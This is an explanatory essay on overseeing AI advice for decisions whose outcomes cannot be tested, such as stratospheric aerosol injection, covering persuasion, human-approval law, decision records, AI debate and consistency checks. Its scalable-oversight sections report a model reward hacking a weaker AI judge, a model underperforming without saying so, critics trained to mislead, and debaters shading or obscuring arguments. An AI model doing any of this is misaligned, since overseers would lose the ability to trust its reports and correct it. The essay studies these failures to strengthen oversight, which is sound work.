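Shaw and Nave (2026) varied feedback and pay together in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to answer some of them wrongly. In one experiment with 450 people, half earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Even with pay and instant feedback, they accepted most of the wrong answers.

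Nobody can give this kind of feedback on an SAI strategy or a new inflation target. Reviewers of such plans will resemble the participants who got explanations but no answers, so the results above probably overstate how well the reviewers would do. Reviewers could practise on cases with known answers, such as simulated planets on which researchers have run every option, or recommendations with planted errors. This would at least teach them what the adviser's mistakes look like, if it makes similar mistakes on the real decision.

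Another remedy is to warn reviewers about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw the system's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A policy that nobody has tried has no standard test, so reviewers could not be shown an accuracy figure. The traffic light could still work, but it would show green for any mistake that all the models share.

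How institutions divide the work may also matter. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation. This finding gives some support to having officials choose the aims and the AI system predict the results.

### Why a convincing case is weak evidence of a sound one

The AI whose advice a reviewer is checking may also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale,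 and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. A system limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

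The participants were members of the public in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. An expert committee with a month to read would be harder to persuade. But AI's advantage was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that would do little to help a government that had acted in the first month.

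An invented example shows what persuasive skill does to the value of being persuaded. Suppose that half of all proposed plans are sound.

- A mediocre advocate convinces the committee of 60% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. When the committee is convinced, the plan is sound 75% of the time.
- A brilliant advocate convinces it of 95% of the sound plans and 85% of the unsound ones. When the committee is convinced, the plan is sound only 53% of the time.

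The committee may feel equally sure in both cases. But with the brilliant advocate, the committee's confidence is almost no evidence that the plan is good, because the members would probably have felt just as sure about a bad one.

In most fields, results eventually expose advice that is persuasive but wrong. An investment adviser who talks clients into bad funds loses those clients, and they learn which arguments to distrust. If results never come, nobody finds out that a persuasive case was wrong. Training an AI adviser can then make the problem worse. If developers reward it for high ratings from reviewers, and no outcome ever contradicts a rating, they are rewarding it for being convincing whether or not it is right.

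Limiting the volume of argument is an easy precaution. A committee could require a short written case with a fixed number of claims and allow enough time to check each one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limits on length and speed reduced the AI system to the level of a very good human debater. Those limits did not make its claims more accurate, so someone would still have to check them.

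### Does requiring human approval help?

Lawmakers have mostly responded to these risks by requiring human involvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and describes three forms. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the aims and reviews overall performance.

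The argument for approval is stronger for untestable decisions than for most others. Stepping in later doesn't help much if the first action does lasting damage, and nobody can review overall performance when there has been only one decision. Approval is the only one of the three that comes before the action. It also gives a person the chance to notice something the system left out, such as a neighbouring country's objection, and it identifies who must answer for the choice.

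Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. In Green's view, the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate without making them safer, and they let agencies and vendors avoid blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes up Green's point that oversight can create an "illusion of control", and adds that individual overseers may become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused.

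The trials in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show how little an approval may add. The AI system's advice was right 75% of the time before review, and 78% of the advice that participants accepted was right. People who hear that experts have approved a plan will probably assume that the review raised its chance of being right by more than three percentage points.

Those participants were not expert committees, and the figure would be higher for reviewers who could catch more errors. Green's objection is convincing against approval as the main safeguard, but it doesn't show that approval is useless when reviewers have real power. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) says such reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation. It calls arrangements without these "fictional human oversight", and recommends testing whether reviewers can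 slow, challenge and stop a system. This is close to the "effective challenge" that bank regulators ask for. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. For untestable advice, reviewers' results on planted errors are about the only such evidence.

Financial regulators have begun to doubt human approval too. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, consider retaining overall accountability more important than human approval. Britain's senior managers regime already applies a similar idea to banks by making a named executive responsible for each important area of the business. That executive can face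 penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there, and so has a reason to pay for independent checks or decide against using a system, whether or not a junior employee has to approve each output.

This approach suits a bank better than a programme to cool the planet, because people can be held responsible for results only once the results are known. The politicians who chose the injection latitudes would probably have left office before anyone could distinguish the effects of the different strategies. A central banker can always argue that the economy would have done worse under another policy. For decisions like these, the public can hold officials to account only for what they knew and how they decided, which is difficult unless the officials recorded both at the time.

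### How far does the EU's oversight duty reach?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

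The duty covers only the uses that the Act classifies as high-risk. Apart from products that already need safety approval, these are uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, where a system affects identifiable people. Here is how the three domains seem to fit:

| Domain | Does the oversight duty apply? |
|---|---|
| SAI | No listed use covers a recommendation about whether or where to inject particles |
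| Monetary policy | No listed use covers advice on interest rates, although credit scoring of individuals is listed |
| Epidemics | No listed use covers advice on lockdowns or school closures, but emergency patient triage and assessing the health risk of people entering the EU are listed |

The last entry would probably cover a system like Eva, which chose travellers for testing at the Greek border. The law therefore covers an epidemic adviser whose recommendations can be checked against laboratory results, but not one that recommends closing every school in the country.

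The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A government or central bank could voluntarily adopt the same standards before then, for any kind of advice, but the Act doesn't require it to.

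### What to write down before acting

In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) argues that accountability must begin well before the final vote, because an AI system can shape a decision by selecting the evidence the committee sees. When AI has played a material part in a decision, Mustacchi wants the institution to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

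To judge the decision itself, and not only the AI system's part in it, later reviewers would need five more things. Public bodies already record a version of each. One model for these records is the *Aqua Book*, the UK government's guide to producing reliable analysis. The Treasury published it in 2015, after modelling errors forced the government to cancel a rail franchise competition. The other models come from central banks.

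| What to record | Existing practice | Example for an SAI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Options rejected, and why | Federal Reserve staff draft alternative policy statements for each meeting | Equal injections at all latitudes; waiting five years |
| Assumptions | The *Aqua Book* asks analysts to document assumptions and uncertainty | Cooling per tonne, with the range across models |
| Dissent | The Bank of England publishes how each committee member voted | One specialist expects more drying in the Sahel |
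| Expected early signs | The Bank of England publishes forecasts with ranges | Particle size and spread after one season |
| Conditions for stopping | The Bank of England's 2013 guidance on interest rates | Ozone loss above a stated level starts a gradual phase-out |

Records of a decision need to describe the rejected options in as much detail as the chosen one, including what the adviser predicted for each. The British dispute over whether an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives arose partly because a paper had not made clear which measures were introduced earlier in its alternative scenario. If officials write down the alternatives before they act, later investigators will at least agree on what they are comparing. The alternatives can be kept secret at the time and still be reviewed later, as the Federal Reserve does by releasing its staff's alternatives about five years after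 each meeting.

Reviewers should record dissent both before they discuss the plan and in the final vote. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated interest-rate committee, discussion increased agreement without making the predictions more accurate. Human committees may not behave like simulated ones, but a note of what each member thought beforehand takes little time to write. It would show whether members changed their minds because of new evidence or moved towards the AI system's recommendation without any.

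A measurement can serve as an early check on a plan only if the result comes soon and would be different if the plan were wrong. For SAI, global average temperature wouldn't reveal a poor strategy, because every strategy aims at the same value, and regional climate results would come too late. Measurements of the particles would come within months. They couldn't show that the injection latitudes were the best choice, but particles that grew much larger than predicted would mean that the plan's figure for cooling per tonne was wrong.

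The Bank of England's guidance of August 2013 is a good example of a stopping rule. The Bank said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. It listed three conditions that would cancel the promise sooner: a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months' time, a rise in the public's long-run inflation expectations, or a threat to financial stability. The Bank had expected unemployment to take until about 2016 to reach 7%, but by February 2014 it was already 7.1%, and the Bank replaced the guidance. Because the threshold was public, people could see within six months that the forecast behind the policy had been wrong, but not whether keeping rates low had been a mistake.

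## Can AI debate and similar methods work without an answer key?

Good records help people judge a decision later, but they don't help a committee find flaws in a plan before acting, and reviewers working alone often miss them. Scalable oversight methods let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system, often with help from other AI. Three well-studied methods are debates between AI systems, AI-written critiques, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. So far these methods are mostly confined to research, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in October, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

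### Checking instead of producing

Few people could quickly find two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer. Someone who can only check answers can therefore supervise a system that is much better at finding them.

Some answers are too hard to check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested using a second AI system to help check them. In their example, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion program has chosen a good move. But if another copy of the program plays the best replies it can find until the game ends, the novice can count the score.

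The comparison with Go fails for policy advice because nobody can see how a policy turns out before choosing it. The effects of an SAI plan take decades to unfold, and the effects of rejected plans are never observed. Policy also has no equivalent of Go's rules for determining the winner, such as a rule for deciding how much Arctic ice is worth a drier Sahel. An overseer can still check parts of the advice, such as a calculation or a citation, and debate is a way to find the parts that matter.

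### How a debate works

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Developers train both systems to win. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

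A debate can be short because the debaters only have to pursue the point they disagree on. Suppose they disagree about the result of a computer simulation with a million steps, which the judge has no time to rerun. One debater states the simulation's state at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They keep dividing the disputed part in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can calculate by hand.

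Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a proposed answer to any problem in the class NP. By watching a perfectly played debate, the same judge could decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes simulations too long for anyone to rerun. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the final step.

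The halving method also fails if the simulation involves chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random outcome at every step, so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very unlikely. For example, the debater could mislead a judge with a run of dry years in a climate simulation. The 2018 paper also gives a simpler limit, which is that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same limit applies to debates about the climate under an SAI strategy that governments reject, because nobody will ever observe that climate.

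In the first test, the judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won for 88.9% of the images. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

### Debates with human judges

Most later experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. Consultancy is close to how people already use AI advice, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Results between 2022 and 2024 were mixed. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did better mainly when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and its advantage shrank when the judge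 could read the text too.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single adviser on contested claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, took part in 448 sessions of each kind. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was clear among judges with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

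This comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Their figures imply that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would do at least as well as people who watched a debate. Debate helps most when the adviser is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong, as with untestable advice.

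*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so about half of the gain could have come from making people doubt their mistaken beliefs without teaching them anything. Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence, produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

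Other experiments are less encouraging. In the chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading an argument for each answer still left people no more accurate than the chatbot alone. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can tip a verdict. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or an early framing of the evidence that was hard to shake off. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. (The uncertainty runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single trick had a statistically significant effect.)

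The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen without that filter would probably have less effect. But developers who train a debater to win also select for whatever persuades the judge.

### Critiques and AI judges

In the simplest form of debate, one system answers, another critiques the answer, and a judge reads both. Elasky and colleagues tested this by asking AI judges whether a stronger model's solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles were correct. They compared five pairs of models, using a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although one of those gains was only 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over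 the first critique.

Critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both before relying on a critic. This pattern comes from only five pairs, so it is a hypothesis, though a sensible one. A committee could watch whether its members check a critic's claims about an SAI plan, but it couldn't measure whether the critic is better than they are at recognising good plans, because that requires plans already known to be good or bad.

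AI judges matter because people don't have time to judge every answer during training. But watching a debate doesn't always make an AI judge more accurate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got better results by having two AI advisers cooperate instead of compete. The advisers looked together for the crux of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weaker AI judges were then right on 62.1% of expert-level exam questions, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the method assumes that the advisers are honest, and the researchers used only questions that at least one adviser had answered correctly. When both advisers are wrong, cooperating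 may only make them more convincing.

The best evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted the solution. The model soon learned to fool the judge, an example of reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. As training continued, the judge accepted more solutions even though fewer of them were right.

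The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability is valuable when there is no answer key, because developers could not tell when to stop training. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

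### Training a strong model on weak labels

Developers can also train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and hope that it learns the task instead of the supervisor's mistakes. This is called weak-to-strong training. In the original 2023 experiments, strong models did better than their weak supervisors but not as well as models trained on the correct answers.

Researchers measure progress by the share of that gap they recover:

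(student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and a model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and that model, a share of 0.75. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the company's researchers reached a share of 0.23 in seven days using two small models, and Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results did not carry over to production. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained strong models only on the weak labels that a filter classified as trustworthy. These models did nearly as well as models trained on correct answers in general knowledge, maths and chess puzzles.

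A student model can learn to ignore its teacher's random errors because they don't form a pattern, but it is much more likely to learn a consistent mistake. If officials approved every practice plan that restored the average temperature, even at the expense of rainfall in the tropics, a strong model trained on their approvals could learn to produce plans that dry out the tropics. Nobody could calculate the share recovered for SAI plans, because the formula needs the score of a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic similarly distinguishes research problems whose outcomes can be graded from those whose outcomes can't, and considers automated research already practical for the first kind.

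### What would justify carrying the results over?

In all these experiments the researchers knew, or could look up, who was right:

| Study | What the judge decided | Where the correct answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a claim about COVID-19 was true | Experts who checked it against journal articles |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements was true | The researchers, who wrote one of each |
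| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | Who committed the crime | The end of the story |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which answer to an exam question was right | The exam's answer key |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether a program or puzzle solution worked | Test cases and hidden solutions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether a maths answer was right | A reference answer |

One could argue that it doesn't matter that the test questions had an answer key, because the judges didn't have the answers and Kenton's team also kept them out of the training. To the judge, a test question therefore looks much like a question that nobody can answer.

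Even when the judge doesn't know the answer, a debater arguing for the truth about a program or a detective story has evidence to point to. A wrong program fails on some input, which an honest critic can find and show to the judge, and a detective story contains clues to the culprit. That evidence may be why honesty wins as often as it does. If two systems debate next century's rainfall in the Sahel, neither may have decisive evidence, and the more persuasive one could win.

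Judges' accuracy could depend heavily on how often debates turn up a decisive fact. Suppose, as an invented example, that judges are right 90% of the time when a debate turns up such a fact and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If debates do so on 60% of test questions but only 10% of policy questions, the same judges, hearing the same debaters, would score 74% on the test questions and 54% on the policy questions.

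Therefore, only the judge's skill at particular kinds of checks carries over. Experiments in which judges looked up facts are relevant evidence if a policy debate comes down to whether a simulation produced a certain number, but not if it comes down to whether the simulation represents the stratosphere accurately. Researchers could make their results more useful by reporting accuracy separately for debates that ended in something the judge could check and debates that didn't. They could also hold debates about the unpublished simulated planets described earlier, where they can run every option and the question is at least about climate policy. Kenton and colleagues call the transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most critical open question about their method.

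### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even when a correct answer exists, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake by splitting a simple question into a great many difficult sub-claims, at least one of them false. The honest opponent may be certain the argument is wrong but unable to say where, and loses because the rules require naming the faulty part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It occurred in an earlier experimental study of debate, in 2020.

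*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each sub-claim is. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the argument has a flaw that neither system can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities to all the sub-claims, and the prover, which bears the burden of its own muddled argument, can't show that any particular one is unreasonable.

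They prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover without much more computing effort. For an honest prover to win, the argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. This condition rules out some good arguments. Suppose a plan works only if ten independent claims are all true. At 99% each, it has a 90% chance of working, but at 95% each it has only a 60% chance, and few people can reliably tell 95% from 99% on a question about the stratosphere.

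Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard rejecting such arguments as erring on the side of safety, and for most uses they are right. For SAI, rejecting them would probably mean that no debater could establish that one strategy beats another by a few per cent of rainfall, which seems right given current knowledge. The proof also assumes that human judgment can settle the sub-claim on which a debate ends, so it does not help when that sub-claim is itself a prediction that nobody can check.

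### True statements that mislead

A debater can also win honestly and still do harm, because a correct answer usually has many true arguments for it and the debater chooses which to use. In a debate about rainfall, an adviser could win with accurate figures while always taking its examples from simulations that make one supplier's aircraft look reliable. The committee would reach the right verdict on rainfall but also form a view about the aircraft that nobody had examined.

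*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. If the debater shades every report slightly in the same direction, each one survives a challenge. The amount of unrelated information the debater passes to the judge grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shading. Halving the shading cuts the amount per round to a quarter, but four times as many rounds restore the total.

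The proposed remedy is to look for a consistent lean across many rounds instead of checking each report alone. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of shading that was modeled. Nobody has yet shown how often language models would shade their reports this way in real debates. Still, a correct verdict doesn't show that the rest of what the judge learned was fair, as the researchers point out. A committee could ask each side to list the strongest evidence it left out, and have someone outside the debate look for more.

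### An adviser that does not try

A critic may also fail to do its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. When a critic finds nothing wrong with an SAI plan, the committee can't tell whether the plan is sound, the plan has a flaw the critic couldn't find, or the critic held back.

In a related test, Kenton's team instructed the solver to give wrong answers and then trained it in the debate game as usual. It learned to ignore the instruction and ended up about as accurate as before, presumably because correct answers were easier to defend. The researchers call this a fairly mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a habit learned in training. When they used a weaker judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge accepted them.

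Planted errors can partly help here too. If a critic misses flaws that it has caught in similar plans before, the cause may be something other than difficulty. This works only if the critic can't tell the practice plans from the real one. Using critics from different developers may also help, because they are less likely to hold back for the same reason. Mixing developers also gives some protection against unintentional oversights. These are a particular risk when both debaters are copies of one model, as they were in several of these experiments.

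### Splitting up an SAI recommendation

Take the language model's recommendation to inject at 15° and 30° in both hemispheres, with the aim of cooling the planet by 1°C. "Is this the best plan?" is a poor question for a debate, because it mixes facts that someone could look up with predictions and preferences. The committee could first ask what would have to be true for the recommendation to be right:

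| Sub-claim | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| In the cited simulations, this plan changes tropical rainfall less than equatorial injection does | A debate can settle it | The published results |
| The same is true in climate models from other families | Needs new data | New simulations |
| The particles will grow to the predicted size | Needs new data | Experiments in the stratosphere |
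| Winds will spread the particles as predicted | Needs new data | A larger release, tracked for a season |
| The Sahel will get more rain than it would have under equatorial injection | Can never be observed directly | Nothing, though better models would help |
| Steady tropical rainfall matters more than extra Arctic ice | Value choice | A decision by the governments |
| 1°C is the right amount of cooling | Value choice that depends on disputed facts | A decision by the governments |

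On the first sub-claim, one debater might say that the plan halves the change in rainfall, and the other that it makes no difference. They would soon find that one had averaged over land and the other over land and sea. The judge could open the data and see which average the recommendation had used. Debate has done well in experiments on this kind of question, and settling it could quickly expose a bad recommendation.

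In a debate about particle size, by contrast, one side would cite the simulations, and the other would reply that they all model particle growth in similar ways. The judge could confirm both statements and still not know how large the particles would be. The right verdict is that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, so the rules should allow this verdict, even though AI advice seems to make people less willing to give it. The debaters could still help by agreeing on which measurement would settle the question and stating what each expects it to show.

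A debate about Arctic ice and tropical rain can reveal a value choice hidden in the recommendation. If an adviser called its plan "best" because the plan gave every square kilometre equal weight, a critic could point out that hardly anyone lives in the Arctic while hundreds of millions of people depend on tropical rain. But two judges who accept every fact could still choose differently. In the 2018 paper's example of choosing a holiday, the traveller is the judge, so the traveller's preferences decide. If the judge's preferences decided for SAI, a few committee members, or whichever AI system had replaced them, would be making a choice that belongs to governments and their citizens.

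A committee that splits up a recommendation should keep a debater's success on one row from influencing the verdicts on others. A debater who has just won three arguments about published figures will sound more credible on the Sahel without knowing any more about it. Different judges could take different rows, or the same judges could record a verdict on each before hearing the next. A critic should also check the list for omissions. This one leaves out what would happen if the injections stopped suddenly, and if both debaters had overlooked that, debating the seven rows would not have revealed it.

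## Can an adviser be scored if the truth is never revealed?

A debate gives a verdict on one recommendation. A committee that takes advice from the same AI system for years also needs to know how reliable the system is, which is usually measured by counting its right answers. If nobody will ever learn the right answers, the committee has to measure something else. It could check whether the system's answers are consistent with each other, how well the system does on related questions, how much its answers reveal about other advisers' answers, whether specialists can rule its answers out, or what happens in the first few months after it acts on a recommendation.

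### Do the answers fit together?

Suppose an adviser says there is a 45% chance that an SAI plan will dry the Sahel. In separate conversations, it gives a 40% chance that the particles will grow large, a 50% chance of drying if they do, and a 10% chance of drying if they don't. By those figures, the chance of drying should be

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

At least one of the four answers must be wrong, and the committee can find this out without waiting for any rain.

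In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed searching for such contradictions when people can't judge individual answers. They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. In 200,000 positions without pawns, they rotated or mirrored the board, which makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of the positions, this moved the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

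A contradiction in a forecaster's probabilities can be measured by the profit it guarantees a gambler. If a forecaster gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each, a gambler can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this measure to score language models on ten kinds of check, then compared the scores with the models' accuracy once the outcomes were known. On questions from prediction markets, models with fewer contradictions in their conditional probabilities were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. Checking whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100% was less informative, with a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. The study covered only a few models, and better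 models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the link may be weaker among models of similar ability.

Current models pass the simple checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven of them harder checks like the Sahel example, in which the model has to infer a hidden cause from records. The two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own figures by less than two percentage points on average. Potash built the questions so that the correct probabilities were known, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency. Inconsistency was still a useful warning, because for every model, answers with large contradictions were at least twice as far from the truth as answers with very small ones.

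An adviser's answers can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every yes-or-no question passes several of the checks. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains the general reason with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities is safe from guaranteed losses exactly when it fits some possible probability distribution, which need not be the right one. For example, if an adviser takes all its probabilities from the same hundred runs of one climate model, counting the share of runs in which each event happens, those probabilities will never contradict each other, whatever the model leaves out.

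Developers can also remove the contradictions without removing the errors. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reconciling a model's forecasts for related events. The error column shows the change in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1).

| Method | Contradictions | Forecast error |
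|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | All removed | 2.8% lower |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them | All removed | 4.0% higher |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | 82 to 90% removed | 9.3% lower |

The trained model was the most accurate, although it left some contradictions. Without the forecaster's reasoning, its improvement shrank to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning rather than from consistency. Yuan and colleagues also trained it on questions whose outcomes they knew, which nobody could do for SAI strategies.

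The checks need care when advice affects the outcome it predicts. An adviser might predict 2% inflation if the central bank publishes a forecast of 2%, and 4% if it publishes a forecast of 4%. Both answers could be right, because businesses set their prices partly based on the forecast. Fluri and colleagues say their method does not yet handle such cases.

### Does the adviser do well on related questions?

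People who estimate the risk of a volcanic eruption or a collapsing ice sheet have faced this problem for decades. Many use the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. The organisers ask experts the questions they care about, mixed with "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the others.

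For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. There should be a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the method scores an expert. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in a bin and *p* the share that should have, the mismatch is

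2N × Σ s × ln(s / p),

summed over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions:

| Expert | Truth below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
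| B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert C was far too confident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The organisers multiply the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can score well just by giving wide ranges. They may also give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off. If all three experts gave equally narrow ranges, B would have about 750 times as much weight as C.

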